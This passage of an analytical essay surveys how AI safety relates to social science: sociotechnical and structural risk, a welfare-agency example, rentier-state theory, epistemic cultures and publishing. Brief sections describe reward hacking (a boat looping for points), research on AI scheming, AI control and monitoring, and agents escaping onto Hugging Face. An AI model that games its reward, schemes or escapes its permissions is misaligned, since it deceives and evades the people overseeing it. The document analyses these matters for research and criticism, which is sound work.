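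In AI safety, writers began using "sociotechnical" to demand reform. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the case that Lazar and Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made against a narrowly technical approach. They wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the wider systems of people and institutions that the technology belongs to. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues turned similar ideas into projects, such as investigating AI accidents in their social context and working out who should be liable for them. In *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, Stone describes a 2024 session at which Andrew Smart and colleagues went further. They presented safety as a social, organisational and political challenge, drew on labour studies and stressed participation.

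In all these uses, "sociotechnical" describes how much a researcher includes in a study. It doesn't pick out a kind of harm, because a bank run and a racist chatbot can both be studied sociotechnically. That is probably why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found "sociotechnical AI safety" too unclear to include in their count. It also makes the word easy for a mixed group to agree on, but the group still has to say what it is studying.

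### Slow catastrophes and the scope of AI safety

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds by how the catastrophe happens. A decisive risk involves an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the planet's resources for its own goal. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes irreversible collapse.

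Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments and companies watch everyone. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Ethics researchers already study most of the harms in this scenario, so the distinction gives them and safety researchers a shared problem. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh relies on the distinction to argue that debates about surviving AI consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen.

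Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it encourages researchers to watch for critical thresholds, but does not say where those thresholds lie, so regulators do not yet know what to watch for.

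For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes international controls like those on nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. Gradual disempowerment is closely related to accumulative risk but does not require a collapse, since people could lose their influence over an economy that runs smoothly.

How much of this belongs to AI safety depends on how AI safety is defined, which is also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want the field to cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias. They reject definitions limited to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. Their best argument is that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, the text a language model learned from can lead it to produce both hate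 speech and instructions for making bombs.

They also argue, less convincingly, that their broad definition would reduce harm the most. They imagine a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and compare it with communities that rule some projects out from the start. The first community prevents the most harm almost by definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no data on whether a broader name would lead real funders to rank projects that way. They also acknowledge that their definition, which is framed around harm reduction, doesn't naturally cover questions about power and legitimacy. This omission matters for structural risk because people may reasonably object to a company's power over them before the company has hurt anyone.

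### Forty welfare agencies and one model

Suppose 40 welfare agencies decide claims with software built on the same AI model. The model tends to mistake irregular earnings for undeclared work, so it rejects claims from many people who have several part-time jobs. Each agency bought the software lawfully to clear a backlog. Caseworkers can overrule the model but rarely do, because they must write a justification every time. With 40 different models there might be just as many mistakes, but they would fall on different people. Because the agencies share one model, a claimant who moves to another region meets the same error again.

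| Definition | Does the case fit? | What it makes visible | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural injustice | Yes, if the people involved followed accepted rules | Benefit rules designed around a steady wage | Everyone who takes part, including voters | Collective action to change the rules |
| Structural risk | Yes, if budget pressure would push any agency the same way | Agencies losing the staff who could work without the model | Whoever sets the budgets and incentives | New purchasing rules, and enough trained staff to switch back |
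| Systemic risk in finance | Only if the failure spreads, for instance by swamping the appeal courts | Many agencies failing together | A supervisor of the whole system | Stress tests, and limits on sharing one model |
| Systemic risk in the EU AI Act | Probably not, since an older model could do the job | Whether the harm depends on frontier capabilities | The company that provides the model | Risk assessment and safeguards by that company |
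| Sociotechnical harm | Yes | Paperwork that discourages caseworkers from overruling the model | Designers and managers | Redesigned jobs and appeals |
| Accumulative existential risk | Only as one contribution among many | Lost trust in the state, on top of other disruptions | Oversight bodies in several sectors | Shared monitoring |

The case would fit at least three categories in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues: discrimination, the economy and fundamental rights. It also involves two of their 50 sources of risk: reliance on a few dominant models and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many parties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on the case as AI safety, but people who reserve that term for research on catastrophes would not.

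Under EU law, the software could wrongly refuse public benefits to thousands of people without posing a "systemic risk". The Act does cover it as a "high-risk" system, because it helps decide who receives those benefits. But the duties for high-risk systems apply to each system and its users, and Carey warns of a blind spot between the rules for models and the rules for systems. If the 40 agencies had bought several products built on the same model, each product could pass its own assessment without anyone adding up the errors across all of them.

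The remedies can also conflict. A financial regulator might want agencies to use different models so that they do not all fail together, but if they share a model, a single correction repairs all 40 agencies. Splitting the market would mean each flaw affects fewer agencies but is harder for claimants' lawyers to find, and it would not fix benefit rules that assume a steady wage. The facts can also change the classification. If the vendor knew about the error and hid it, ordinary liability applies, and calling the harm structural would help the vendor escape blame.

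### Disputes about words, facts and values

A good way to find out whether a disagreement is only verbal is to describe the case without the disputed word. If an economist and a safety researcher describe the 40 agencies without saying "systemic", they may find that they agree on how many people the model wrongly refuses, who those people are, and that the welfare offices are still running. In that case, they disagree only about whether "systemic" implies a breakdown.

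Some disputes over labels have practical consequences, however, and telling people that they are only arguing about words will not end them. A charity and an AI company that argue over "systemic risk" under the AI Act are really arguing about who must pay for an assessment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that the boundaries of "AI safety" as a field affect who gets funding and whom governments consult.

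Other disagreements remain after the ban because they are about facts. Researchers could investigate whether another company's model would refuse the same people, whether caseworkers would overrule the model more often if they had less paperwork, and whether people who wrongly lose their benefits stop trusting the state. Whether many such harms could add up to the collapse of civilisation is also a factual question, but it is far harder to test.

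Disagreements about values can remain even when everyone accepts the same facts, so more data may not settle them. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5,000 claims a year, while caseworkers used to wrongly refuse 6,000, spread more evenly across claimants. Some members of a group would prefer the model because fewer people suffer. Others would object that the same people now suffer repeatedly, or that a private company's software should not decide who gets public money.

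### Describing the harm before naming it

A group from several fields can avoid many disputes over terms by describing a harm in ordinary words before anyone labels it. Four entries are enough to start with, and they are shown here for the welfare case.

1. Mechanism: how AI leads to the harm, step by step. The model misreads irregular earnings, and caseworkers seldom overrule it because doing so takes time.
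2. Harmed party: who loses what, and compared with which alternative. People with several part-time jobs lose income that a careful caseworker would have granted.
3. Time scale: when the harm starts, how fast it grows and whether anyone can reverse it. Refusals begin at once, while the loss of experienced staff takes years and is harder to undo.
4. Evidence: what the group has observed, what it has inferred, and what would change its mind. Appeal records might show the refusals, but the loss of staff is a forecast.

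The group chooses a label only after this, and writes down whose definition it is using. In this case, it might call the refusals a structural injustice in Young's sense and the loss of staff a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Using one word for both would hide the fact that these are different claims with different evidence.

The procedure is untested and could fail in several ways. Asking for a mechanism favours people who already have a theory. Claimants may know that the refusals are wrong long before anyone can explain them, and Uuk and colleagues list the difficulty of recognising harm and tracing its causes among their sources of risk. The group should therefore accept "unknown" as the mechanism. When asked who is harmed, people may answer "humanity", which conceals who would lose first. An objection about illegitimate power may have no harmed party to name, and the group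 should record it anyway.

Discussing time scales can revive the disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive, especially for accumulative risks, which have no obvious date. A group can record a range instead of a compromise. Members may also reject one another's evidence, which the procedure will expose but not resolve. If a senior member speaks first, the others may just agree, so it is better for people to fill in the entries separately before they talk.

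Plain descriptions also have a drawback, because researchers find earlier work by searching for labels. A group that describes its problem as "many offices making the same mistake" may never find the literature on structural injustice, and could spend a year rediscovering Young's ideas.

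## Finding and crediting earlier social science

Critics say AI safety researchers often rediscover known ideas without crediting the earlier work. The complaint is easiest to document in natural language processing, an older, neighbouring technical field that studies how computers handle text. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in that field are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability research, who they say avoid mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Transformer's main funder also pays for much AI safety research, so the outlet is unlikely to be hostile to the field.

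When a new idea resembles an old one, the later author may have copied it without credit, found it independently, borrowed it openly or added something that the earlier field lacked. The last two often occur together. Neither copying nor independent discovery leaves a citation, so anyone who alleges copying needs evidence from outside the text. Open borrowing is easy to check, and it is more common in AI safety than the critics suggest.

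### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking happens when an AI system trained to earn a score finds a way to earn it without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to drive the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race.

The economist Charles Goodhart had noticed something similar in 1975 in British monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. In the same decade the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will damage the process it was meant to monitor. Schools that drill pupils for a test are the usual example. Campbell's version is closer to the boat, since Goodhart's relationships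 can break down without anyone gaming them.

AI researchers did not hide this ancestry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that made reward hacking a standard topic, discusses Goodhart's law by name. Later work then added something that neither Goodhart nor Campbell had. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and used a larger model to stand in for the preferences themselves. They wrote *d* for how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point (technically, the square root of a measure called KL divergence). When they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the change in the true score followed the formula

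*d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and all the gain has gone by the time *d* reaches 10.

This extends the earlier work because it estimates when to stop optimising, at least in that experiment. But a formal restatement can leave out part of the original idea. Campbell worried about what happens to the school as well as to the test scores, and the formula does not include effects on the school.

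### Alignment and incomplete contracts

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone hires another person whose interests differ from their own and whose work is hard to observe. Shareholders have this problem with managers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced a wide audience to the problem of controlling advanced AI, applied the term to the relationship between developers and their AI.

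The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took the comparison further in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Neither an employment contract nor a reward function can cover every situation. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't cover it, because law and custom fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same norms. They credited the economists throughout and added the question of how to build this ability, which economists had little reason to ask because human workers already have it.

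Some of the older theory does not apply to AI systems. An employee arrives with preferences that the employer has to work around, while developers partly create an AI system's preferences. Employees also respond to wages, dismissal and lawsuits, which have no obvious equivalent for a language model. A safety researcher may therefore be right to set much of contract theory aside after reading it.

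Others kept calling for social science as if nobody had yet applied it to alignment. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) proposed treating alignment as a social science problem because the social sciences already have models for understanding and aligning motivation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had done this with one such model years earlier. Writing from within AI safety, Irving and Askell had also asked for help in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), but mainly with experiments on how people judge arguments and answer questions. Those experiments would interest a psychologist more than someone who studies firms or governments.

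### Accidents

The charge is stronger for accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, that some systems will produce disasters however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread before anyone can intervene. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, since a system can kill people even when every component works as specified.

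*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety research neglects this tradition. It says most of the field either tries to improve the component, with better benchmarks or alignment training, or does audits and paperwork without considering how they would lead to safety. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had already made a related criticism of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by comparing its categories with real incidents, and Dobbe has since applied Leveson's work directly to AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, also argues that the field should see itself as part of the wider tradition of technological safety.

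A researcher who looks only at a model's errors has missed Perrow's idea, not reused it without credit, so "rediscovery" is the wrong word for this failure. The neglect was never complete, though, since Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI by name in 2018.

Technical researchers can reply that their critics don't read their work either. The description in *Unsafe at any AUC* doesn't fit AI control, research that assumes a model may be trying to cause harm and designs monitoring and permissions accordingly. It also doesn't fit safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety that AI companies have adopted from industries such as nuclear power. Both are closer to Leveson's approach than to benchmarking. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, ethics researchers ignore safety papers at least as often as safety researchers ignore ethics papers.

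### States that no longer need their citizens

Political scientists have debated for more than fifty years a version of the claim behind gradual disempowerment, that states neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. As Ross (2013) recounts in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Mahdavy used "rentier state" in 1970 for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In 1987 Beblawi added two conditions, that the rents go directly to the state and that only a few people are involved in generating them. Both thought such a government would answer less to its citizens and be less likely to spend the money on development, because it would not need to tax them.

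Kulveit and colleagues credit this argument. They cite the 1987 volume that Beblawi edited with Giacomo Luciani, as well as Charles Tilly on how states came to depend on their populations and Margaret Levi on why people pay taxes. But the 1987 volume is their only source on rentier states, and it belongs to a tradition whose scholars expect oil-rich rulers to be generous.

Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare* that rentier-state theorists expect rulers to pacify the whole population with welfare, whereas later formal models predict that a small elite will keep the money for itself. Both outcomes have occurred. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.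 In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for broad welfare when they fear an organised mass movement that threatens to overthrow the central government, as one did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Separatist movements do not have this effect, because people who want their own country rarely give up that goal in return for better hospitals. In oil states that faced a threat to the central government, secondary-school enrolment in the 15 years after it began was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that did not, though the evidence on primary schools was mixed.

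This does not refute Kulveit and colleagues. One of their scenarios is "relative disempowerment", in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a rich autocracy with good hospitals resembles it fairly closely. But it does change which part of their argument matters most. They treat tax revenue and the security forces as two separate ways a state depends on its people. If rulers build hospitals because they fear revolt, the end of wage taxes matters less than whether automated police could make revolt impossible.

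Another paper that Kulveit and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. They cite *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan, 2022) for the idea that states provided mass education because they depended on their citizens, and they stress the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But Paglayan's theory is that frightened elites turned to mass schooling after outbreaks of violence, to teach obedience.

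### What the "intelligence curse" borrows and adds

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, borrow more openly and cite more of the literature. They named their idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse than others. They cite the standard works, quote Eibl and Hertog at length and explain that Norway escaped because it was already a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy when it found oil. They then describe how AI differs from oil. Some of the differences strengthen their case, but others make the comparison less apt.

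| | Oil in a classic rentier state | AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Foreign buyers | Customers at home and abroad |
| Who receives the money first | The state | Companies, which the state then has to tax |
| Who produces it | A few workers | Fewer still, if automation is nearly complete |
| Does it run out? | Yes, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries | No, and the technology keeps improving |
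| Can it replace soldiers and officials? | No | Possibly |

Drago and Laine rely on the last two rows, which do extend the old theory, but they pay less attention to the problem of collecting the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that much of the profit from AI comes from intellectual property, unlike a robot's income, which is earned where the robot operates. A foreign company can charge its local business a licence fee and book the profit elsewhere. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) adds that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so a fall in labour's share of income worsens their deficits unless growth or cheaper public services offset this. Many countries could therefore lose their wage taxes without gaining anything comparable to oil income. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers without resource wealth to respond to threats with repression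 more often, because they are less able to afford both soldiers and schools.

Drago and Laine also suggest checking where governments get their money to tell when the curse has arrived. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But by this test Norway would have the curse, and Drago and Laine cite Norway as a country that avoided it.

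Drago and Laine reply to Eibl and Hertog that rulers who give way to threats could later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and drones would make the threats less credible. The surveillance argument is stronger. Eibl and Hertog give reasons to expect welfare systems to last once they exist, including that cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. Drago and Laine do not address those reasons, though that protection would also weaken if AI prevented people from rallying.

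The weakest example in *The Intelligence Curse* is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which it describes as having $24 trillion in untapped minerals and very poor citizens. Minerals still in the ground produce no rent, and Ross finds that only oil and, for civil conflict, diamonds from riverbeds are consistently associated with bad outcomes. In the forum discussion, a reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to prove anything. One of the two essayists replied with passages from the literature and noted that its best-known book had nearly 5,000 citations, which shows that the theory is popular but not that it is right.

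Researchers still disagree about how far the political resource curse holds. Ross reports that most studies link oil to longer-lasting autocracy, and that no country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960. The evidence that oil weakens existing democracies is thinner, but a warning to Europe or the United States depends on it. Smith and Waldner find substantial evidence against any political resource curse.

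Part of the disagreement is about statistics. Many studies of welfare compare countries with the same income per person, but oil itself raises income. If a poor country strikes oil and its average income triples, researchers will compare its schools with those of countries that have been rich for decades, and oil will look harmful even if the schools have improved.

So neither work reuses earlier research without credit, and both add something to it. A fairer criticism is that they cite a theory without describing the debate about it, and later authors can then leave out the qualifications altogether. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine had listed the same three countries along with Norway, and had quoted the figures on Oman.

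### Lessons from a chimp

Researchers can also learn from mistakes made in earlier fields. In the 1970s, several psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported remarkable results. The most famous chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, later reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was mostly echoing what his teachers had just signed.

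*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this episode with research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues argue that in both cases researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Terrace's predecessors badly wanted their chimpanzees to talk. Similarly, in a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues write that most of the scheming papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expect very powerful AI soon.

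Transformer stresses that Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously and want more careful claims about it. Their comparison with Terrace's work has limits, because Terrace had one chimpanzee and some tapes, while an AI researcher can run the same test thousands of times, change one sentence in the instructions and examine the network's internal activity. Concern also no longer rests only on contrived tests, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But an escape alone does not show whether a system had a hidden goal or took a forbidden route to the goal it was given. Telling these apart requires the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

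### A search before writing

A short search would have revealed most of the problems in the rentier comparison. The routine below uses that case as its example.

1. State the claim without mentioning AI: "Rulers who do not need their people's taxes neglect them."
2. Collect the names that other fields use for it. A colleague, a librarian or a language model can suggest "rentier state" and "resource curse". Check that any reference the model gives exists.
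3. Read a review and then a serious sceptic, here Ross and then Smith and Waldner.
4. Look up who has cited the founding work and tested it. This leads from the 1987 volume to Eibl and Hertog, whose article is free to read and describes the disagreement in its first paragraph.
5. Write one page on what the old theory predicts, which of its premises AI changes and what follows from the change.
6. Send the page to a specialist and ask what is wrong with it.

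For one concept, this probably takes two or three days, plus an hour or two of the specialist's time. Researchers who expect transformative AI within a couple of years may resent that. Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that their attitude was "We can't be standing around writing." But building an economic model on the assumption that oil states always neglect their citizens would waste far more than three days. The literature on oil and politics runs to hundreds of studies, so a sensible time to stop searching is when new papers only repeat positions already on the page.

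Reviewers can often tell when authors have skipped the literature search. The paper cites a decades-old founding work but no later studies that tested it, or cites a study for a mechanism that the study does not propose. Its country examples all support the same conclusion. It introduces a new term without giving the older one, so specialists are unlikely to find the paper. A long reference list is not good evidence of a proper search, because authors can cite a dozen works on the resource curse and still choose Congo as their example.

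## Whose evidence counts, and where social scientists can publish

A sociologist who has found and credited the earlier literature still has to persuade colleagues who trust other kinds of evidence. The sociologist also has to publish where both those colleagues and a hiring committee will read the work, and few outlets reach both.

### AI safety as an epistemic culture

A community's epistemic culture is the set of shared habits it uses to decide what counts as knowledge and who is an expert. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) applied the concept to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

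Shazeda Ahmed's team worked from documents and interviews. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that the team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to see who was doing AI safety work. They also studied 80,000 Hours, a careers site that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed seemed earnest, and some did not consider themselves effective altruists.

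Ahmed summarised the argument for a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. In Ahmed's account, people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future has enormous moral importance) have merged into a single "epistemic community", which sustains itself in four ways.

- Online communities and career advice. Newcomers read blogs and a small canon of books, such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and look for jobs through 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are.
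- Forecasting. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years will choose different projects from someone who expects it in thirty, so forecasts influence what people work on.
- Research papers. Many go straight onto forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them.
- Prize competitions. A funder picks the question and the judges. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its views about the danger from AI.

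Ahmed also told Overthink that the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation. Its members had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Ahmed, who did fieldwork in China, thought its members drew selectively on geopolitics and accepted crude ideas about Chinese technology.

This kind of study cannot show whether the community's beliefs are true, since correct beliefs can also spread through career advice and prizes. Nor does it show that the community is unusual, because the team examined no other field in the same depth, and economics also has job markets, seminars and a famous prize. Ahmed isn't a neutral observer either. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed called the urgency of AI safety "manufactured" and said that politicians were losing time on speculative risks.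 Ahmed also wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up. The first of those deadlines is 2027, and the pace of AI progress since 2024 has given those people little reason to abandon that expectation.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf put together from papers about power in AI, many of which had not found a publisher elsewhere. A conference had rejected one of Burrell's own. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the computing community and had in effect told their authors not to name power. Outsiders can't check this without the reviews, and good conferences reject most submissions anyway. The contributors also reviewed one another's papers, a weakness that critics of AI safety's forums should recognise.

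### What each side treats as strong evidence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. A group of researchers from different fields might ask whether officials in a ministry could still block an unlawful instruction if AI did most of the paperwork. Each kind of evidence would help answer a different part of that question.

| Evidence | Who tends to trust it | What the group could learn | Usual objection |
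|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Safety researchers | Whether the AI follows unlawful instructions in a test | The test leaves out the ministry |
| Formal argument | Safety theorists, economists | Which assumptions make refusal less likely | The assumptions may be false |
| Forecasts | Safety researchers and their funders | When AI could do most of the work | Nobody can check them yet |
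| Fieldwork | Anthropologists, many sociologists | How officials delay or refuse orders now | One ministry may not be typical |
| History | Historians, political scientists | What happened when earlier governments replaced their staff | AI may be different |
| Testimony | Ethics researchers, affected groups | Pressures that nobody writes down | Witnesses may have an interest |

Ranking these methods also ranks the people who use them. If the group treats experiments on models as its real evidence, the historian ends up only supplying examples for the introduction. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes a similar hierarchy within AI ethics, in which quantified work pushes out lived experience, and proposes "humble technical practices" that state what the numbers cannot capture.

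Safety researchers would find it hard to defend such a ranking by pointing to their own record. If they dismissed an ethnography because nobody had replicated it, they would have to dismiss a good deal of safety research as well. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the field needs stricter standards than the rest of AI because it has to show that a dangerous behaviour will not occur, which good average performance cannot establish. But in a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations. This estimate is weak because one person coded only ten papers. Even with a random sample, the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28%.

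The two traditions also have more in common than the table suggests, because both rely on single cases. One prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a bomb proves that the model can fail. Navaie accordingly considers the 0.1% of tests that a system fails more informative than a score of 99.9%. Similarly, one well-documented office where staff stopped reading the software's recommendations before signing them proves that human oversight can lapse. Neither case shows how often the failure happens, so in either field it is reasonable to object to a single case when the claim is about frequency, but not when the claim is only that the failure can happen.

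### Rank among the social sciences

The social sciences have their own hierarchy, which affects who gets invited. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) compared citations in the leading American journals of economics, sociology and political science from 2000 to 2009. In the sociology journal, 2.3% of references (roughly 550) were to the top 25 economics journals, while only 0.3% of references in the economics journal (roughly 90) were to the top 25 sociology journals. As a share of references, political scientists also cited economists about five times as often as economists cited them.

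In a 2006 survey that Fourcade and colleagues report, 57% of economics professors disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25% of sociology professors and 9% of psychology professors. Only 44 of the 100 economists in the sample replied, so the 57% represents about 25 people, but it fits the pattern in the citations. One eminent economist, criticising the discipline, said that being called "anecdotal" was "the end of you".

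These figures are old, and economists have since become more empirical. But the ranking probably still matters when an AI company or a safety organisation hires "a social scientist". Economists and experimental psychologists use equations and controlled experiments, which a machine learning researcher can follow without much help. A historian of the civil service might know far more about officials who refuse orders, but have no results that can be plotted on a graph. Fourcade and colleagues also cite research on fellowship panels in which economists were more confident than others in judging work outside their field and more likely to side with one another. The members of a mixed panel that includes several economists should therefore agree on how to judge an archival study before they meet.

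### When AI researchers asked for help

Some AI safety researchers have wanted social scientists' help. Irving and Askell asked for it in 2019, while at OpenAI, because they were working on "debate", a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Bali. The other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The hope is that the true and useful answer wins because the opposing system can expose a misleading one.

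Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that there might be a threshold of reasoning ability above which debate would help people do better and below which it would amplify their biases. The AI systems of 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so they planned to have people play the debaters as well as the judge. They wrote that most safety researchers lacked the training to design such experiments. They wanted close collaborators from psychology, political science, law and other fields, and OpenAI advertised full-time posts.

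Irving and Askell's "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" offered social scientists real authority, but over a question that machine learning researchers had chosen. It mostly discussed how to align AI with one person's values, because that was already hard. Many social scientists would start with the disagreements and differences in power between people, which the paper set aside. The jobs that followed seem to have been few, and best suited to cognitive scientists with strong quantitative skills.

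Social scientists have become more involved since then. Irving moved to what is now the UK AI Security Institute and Askell to Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired economists. According to one reader who replied to Transformer's article on insularity, the institute has tried hard to involve traditional academics, with a conference and a grant programme that could fund only half the projects it wanted to support.

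Working inside a company can limit what researchers publish, however. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release and mostly commented on how they would look. People avoided projects they did not expect to get through. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from two unnamed people at one company, but an employee who wanted to study their employer's influence over government would have good reason to worry about getting the work published.

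### Five ways to publish

In the United States, tenure (a permanent university post) usually depends on a review about six years after hiring. Reviewers mainly count the kinds of publication their discipline respects. The table below gives typical cases, but departments differ, so new hires benefit from asking what theirs counts.

| Route | Time to reach readers | Review | Main readers | Value for tenure in social science |
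|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Hours | Public comments afterwards | Safety researchers, including some in companies | Almost none |
| Preprint | Days | Basic screening only | AI researchers of all kinds | Little until a journal accepts it |
| Computing conference | Three months or more | Several reviewers on a fixed timetable | Computer scientists, or ethics researchers at FAccT and AIES | Uncertain, though high in computer science |
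| Social science journal | Often a year or more | Specialists, over several rounds | The author's own discipline | High |
| Book | Several years | Editors and outside readers | The discipline, and sometimes the public | High in history and parts of sociology, low in economics |

The publishing routes that best reach safety researchers therefore do the least for a sociologist's career. Meanwhile, people who search journals won't find the work of safety researchers who post only on forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* covered only peer-reviewed work and acknowledges that this left out LessWrong discussions and preprints, which are often the first outlet for safety research.

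Forums also have barriers to entry. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, gives membership to people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that doing alignment research professionally is not enough. According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues. They say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy. The first reason is worrying for social scientists because it implies that nobody in the group is looking for readers like them.

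### A study that outlives its model

Slow publication is a particular problem in research on AI, because the system studied may be obsolete before the article appears. This could happen to a sociologist studying whether a city council's planning officers really check the decisions that an AI model drafts for them.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company releases model A |
| 2 | The council adopts it, and the sociologist applies for ethics approval |
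| 4–8 | The sociologist sits with the officers, interviews them and runs test cases |
| 7 | The company releases model B |
| 10 | The sociologist posts a preprint and submits the article to a journal |
| 15 | Reviewers ask for more test cases on model A |
| 16 | The company retires model A, so nobody can run them |
| 21 | The article appears |

The journal adds 11 months to the delay, but model B came out three months before the sociologist submitted the article. Even if the journal took only five months, the article would still appear eight months after model B.

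Real publications follow a similar pattern. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) traced 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Of the journal articles that came out after a successor's release and had usable records, 80.6% were already behind a newer model when the journal received them. Even with the journals' own delays left out, preprints covered models about 109 days younger than those in journal submissions. Most of these papers are evaluations, and fieldwork probably takes longer.

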